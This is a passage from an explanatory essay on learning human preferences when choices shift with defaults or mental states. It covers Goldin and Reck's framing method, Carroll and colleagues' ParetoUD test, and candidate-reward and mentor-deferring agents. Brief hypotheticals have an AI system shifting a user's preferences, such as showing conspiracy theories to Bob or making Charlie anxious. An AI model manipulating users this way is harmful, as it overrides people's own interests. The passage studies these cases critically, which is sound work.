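Stronger assumptions make it possible to recover more. Bernheim and Rangel also consider ignoring choices that people make in stages and keeping only those that commit them to a whole plan at once. In an ordinary saving problem, the only best plan is then the one the person prefers at the start. This is partly because nobody can choose their past spending, so later selves never reveal what they think of it.

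### People who ignore the default

Designers often see each person choose only once and can't tell who would have chosen differently in other circumstances. Goldin and Reck (2020) show in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that data from a group can still reveal what some of its members prefer.

Suppose an app asks many people to choose between A and B, and decides at random which option is the default. When A is the default, 80% choose A. When B is the default, 50% do. If making an option the default never turns anyone away from it, anyone who chooses A when B is the default would also choose A when A is the default, so 50% always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 20% who reject A when it is the default always choose B. The other 30% choose whichever option is the default.

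| Group | Share | Choice when A is the default | Choice when B is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 50% | A | A |
| Always choose B | 20% | B | B |
| Follow the default | 30% | A | B |

Of the 70% who choose consistently, about 71% (50/70) prefer A. This assumes that the default doesn't change what people want, and that consistent choosers pick what they prefer. Goldin and Reck point out that the method fails if a bias is present under both defaults. If everyone answered in the evening, changing the default wouldn't reduce the temptation of the clip.

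The designer can't tell what the 30% who follow the default prefer from their choices. The share of the whole group that prefers A could be anywhere from 50%, if none of them prefers A, to 80%, if all of them do. To get a single figure, the designer has to assume how their preferences relate to everyone else's. If they have the same preferences as the consistent choosers, 71% of the whole group prefers A. But people may follow a default because they have little at stake, and having little at stake may be more common among those who prefer A than among those who prefer B.

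Further data can replace part of this assumption. Suppose a reminder to consider both options changes the share choosing A to 75% when A is the default and 60% when B is. Now 85% choose the same option under either default, 15 percentage points more than before, and 10 of those 15 points are people who choose A. So two thirds of the people who stopped following the default prefer A. The calculation assumes that the reminder makes nobody more likely to follow the default and doesn't change anyone's preference. The preferences of the 15% who still follow the default remain unknown.

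If some people deliberately reject defaults, the results get much weaker. Up to 20% of the group could be doing so, and the designer could then conclude only that at least 30% of the whole group prefers A.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a pension plan at a large American company. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% enrolled, and when they had to opt out, 85.9% stayed enrolled. Of the 63% who chose consistently, 78% preferred to enrol. Among those who followed the default, an estimated 71% preferred to enrol if their preferences matched those of consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay. The estimate was 56% if the remaining differences in who followed the default came entirely from how much each employee had at stake. Under either assumption, a majority of all employees preferred to enrol.

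That is useful to an employer choosing one default for everyone, but it doesn't reveal what any particular employee who followed the default wants. The method also gives little information when circumstances strongly affect many people's choices. If 73% of a group picked the article in the morning and 27% in the evening, the share who really preferred it could be anywhere between those figures.

### A policy that every state accepts

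Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires agreement between the circumstances in which a person chooses. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test for people whose reward functions change, using the cognitive states of their DR-MDPs. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every state the person could reach expects at least as much total reward from it as from inaction:

expected reward of the policy under R_θ ≥ expected reward of inaction under R_θ, for every reachable θ

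Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other policy does better by one state's rewards without doing worse by another's. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD. It never adds up or compares the rewards of different states, so natural Bob and influenced Bob don't need to use the same scale.

In one example where the test permits action, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor will prefer whichever career they settle on, but in every state they rank remaining stuck as the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

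Bob's natural and influenced selves disagree. Replacing one step of inaction with one step of conspiracy theories lowers the reward by 110 for natural Bob and raises it by 200 for influenced Bob. Natural Bob would therefore reject any policy that ever shows the theories, so only inaction passes. Diana has the same numbers, so the trainer may not nudge her either. In general, a policy is blocked if the person would prefer inaction in even one reachable state, which is more likely when there are more states the person could reach.

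The alternative is to choose one state of the person and maximise that state's reward function throughout, which Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. Yudkowsky's proposal and attempts to correct for cognitive biases roughly follow this approach.

| Person | What ParetoUD permits | What privileging one state recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Encourage either career | The career of the chosen state, or either if that state is undecided |
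| Bob | Inaction | Inaction (natural) or conspiracy theories (influenced) |
| Diana | Inaction | Inaction (tired) or a nudge (energised) |
| Derek | Inaction | Encouragement to write (ambitious) or inaction (unhappy) |

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that privileged his ambitious state would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was. Privileging a state can therefore move the person out of it. The objective can still give the right result in each case if the designer chooses the right state to privilege, but that choice is the normative assumption that ParetoUD tries to avoid.

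ParetoUD doesn't avoid such assumptions completely. Someone has to decide what counts as inaction, which is difficult for a recommender system that must show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The test also gives a veto to the influenced version of Bob, even though that version will exist only if the system influences him.

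The test is not always cautious, either. In another example, an AI system can get Charlie to drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD recommends a moderate amount of this, and Carroll and colleagues describe that result as hard to assess. They suggest that if only inaction passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system. That seems too strict for Diana's trainer, since she could decide in advance whether she wanted one that nudged her.

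### Keeping several candidate rewards

A system can also keep several candidate reward functions and avoid actions that would be bad under any of them. Suppose the app can't tell whether the article is worth 1 and the clip 0, or the reverse, but a podcast is worth 0.9 in both cases. Showing the article or the clip risks losing 1 compared with the best choice, while showing the podcast loses 0.1 either way. This works because the designer has excluded reward functions under which the podcast is bad.

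Without the podcast, an app that assigned the two cases equal probability would have an expected loss of 0.5 from guessing. It should ask the person when the time and annoyance of giving a reliable answer would be a smaller loss to them than that. But asking helps only if the candidates predict different answers. Asking can't settle whether the person overrates the clip in the evening or the article in the morning, since both explanations fit the same answers.

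When the candidates make different predictions, a system can learn which to trust even from an imperfect person. The method in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives each candidate a weight. It lowers the weight of candidates under which the person chose badly, but doesn't discard them, because the person may have made a mistake. It raises the weight of candidates under which the system's own answer was bad, so that they influence later answers more.

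*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) uses a similar method but adds candidates from a list over time. Suppose the true reward function is added with a hundredth of the maximum total weight, the adjustment rate is 0.1, and the person's choices from then on lose 30 in total. The paper's inequality then limits the program's loss over that period to about 81, however long it runs. The program can also lose up to 1 at each step before the true reward function is added, and if it is never added, the limit doesn't apply. The limit also grows with the person's losses, so it keeps rising if they give in to temptation every evening.

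Such a system may not detect that all its candidate explanations are wrong. Suppose an app considers only two explanations, that the article is better by 1 or that the clip is, and neither includes an evening bonus. It collects 100 answers, mostly in the evening, and 32 favour the article. If it started with even odds, it now favours the clip by e³⁶ to 1, more than a million billion to one. It will stop asking questions, even though the article may be better. Agreement between candidates can also mislead it. If every candidate ranks showing something above showing nothing, the app will never ask whether the person would rather go to sleep.

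One response is to consider far more possibilities and rely on people when the system is unsure. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express. When its uncertainty makes optimising look risky, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero. It also proves that, while optimising, the agent won't cause any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has caused it.

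No computer can calculate a universal prior exactly, and the paper leaves workable approximations to future research. The guarantees also depend on the mentors. If an agent's only mentor were the person choosing in the evening, the agent could meet the performance guarantee by showing clips as often as that person would.
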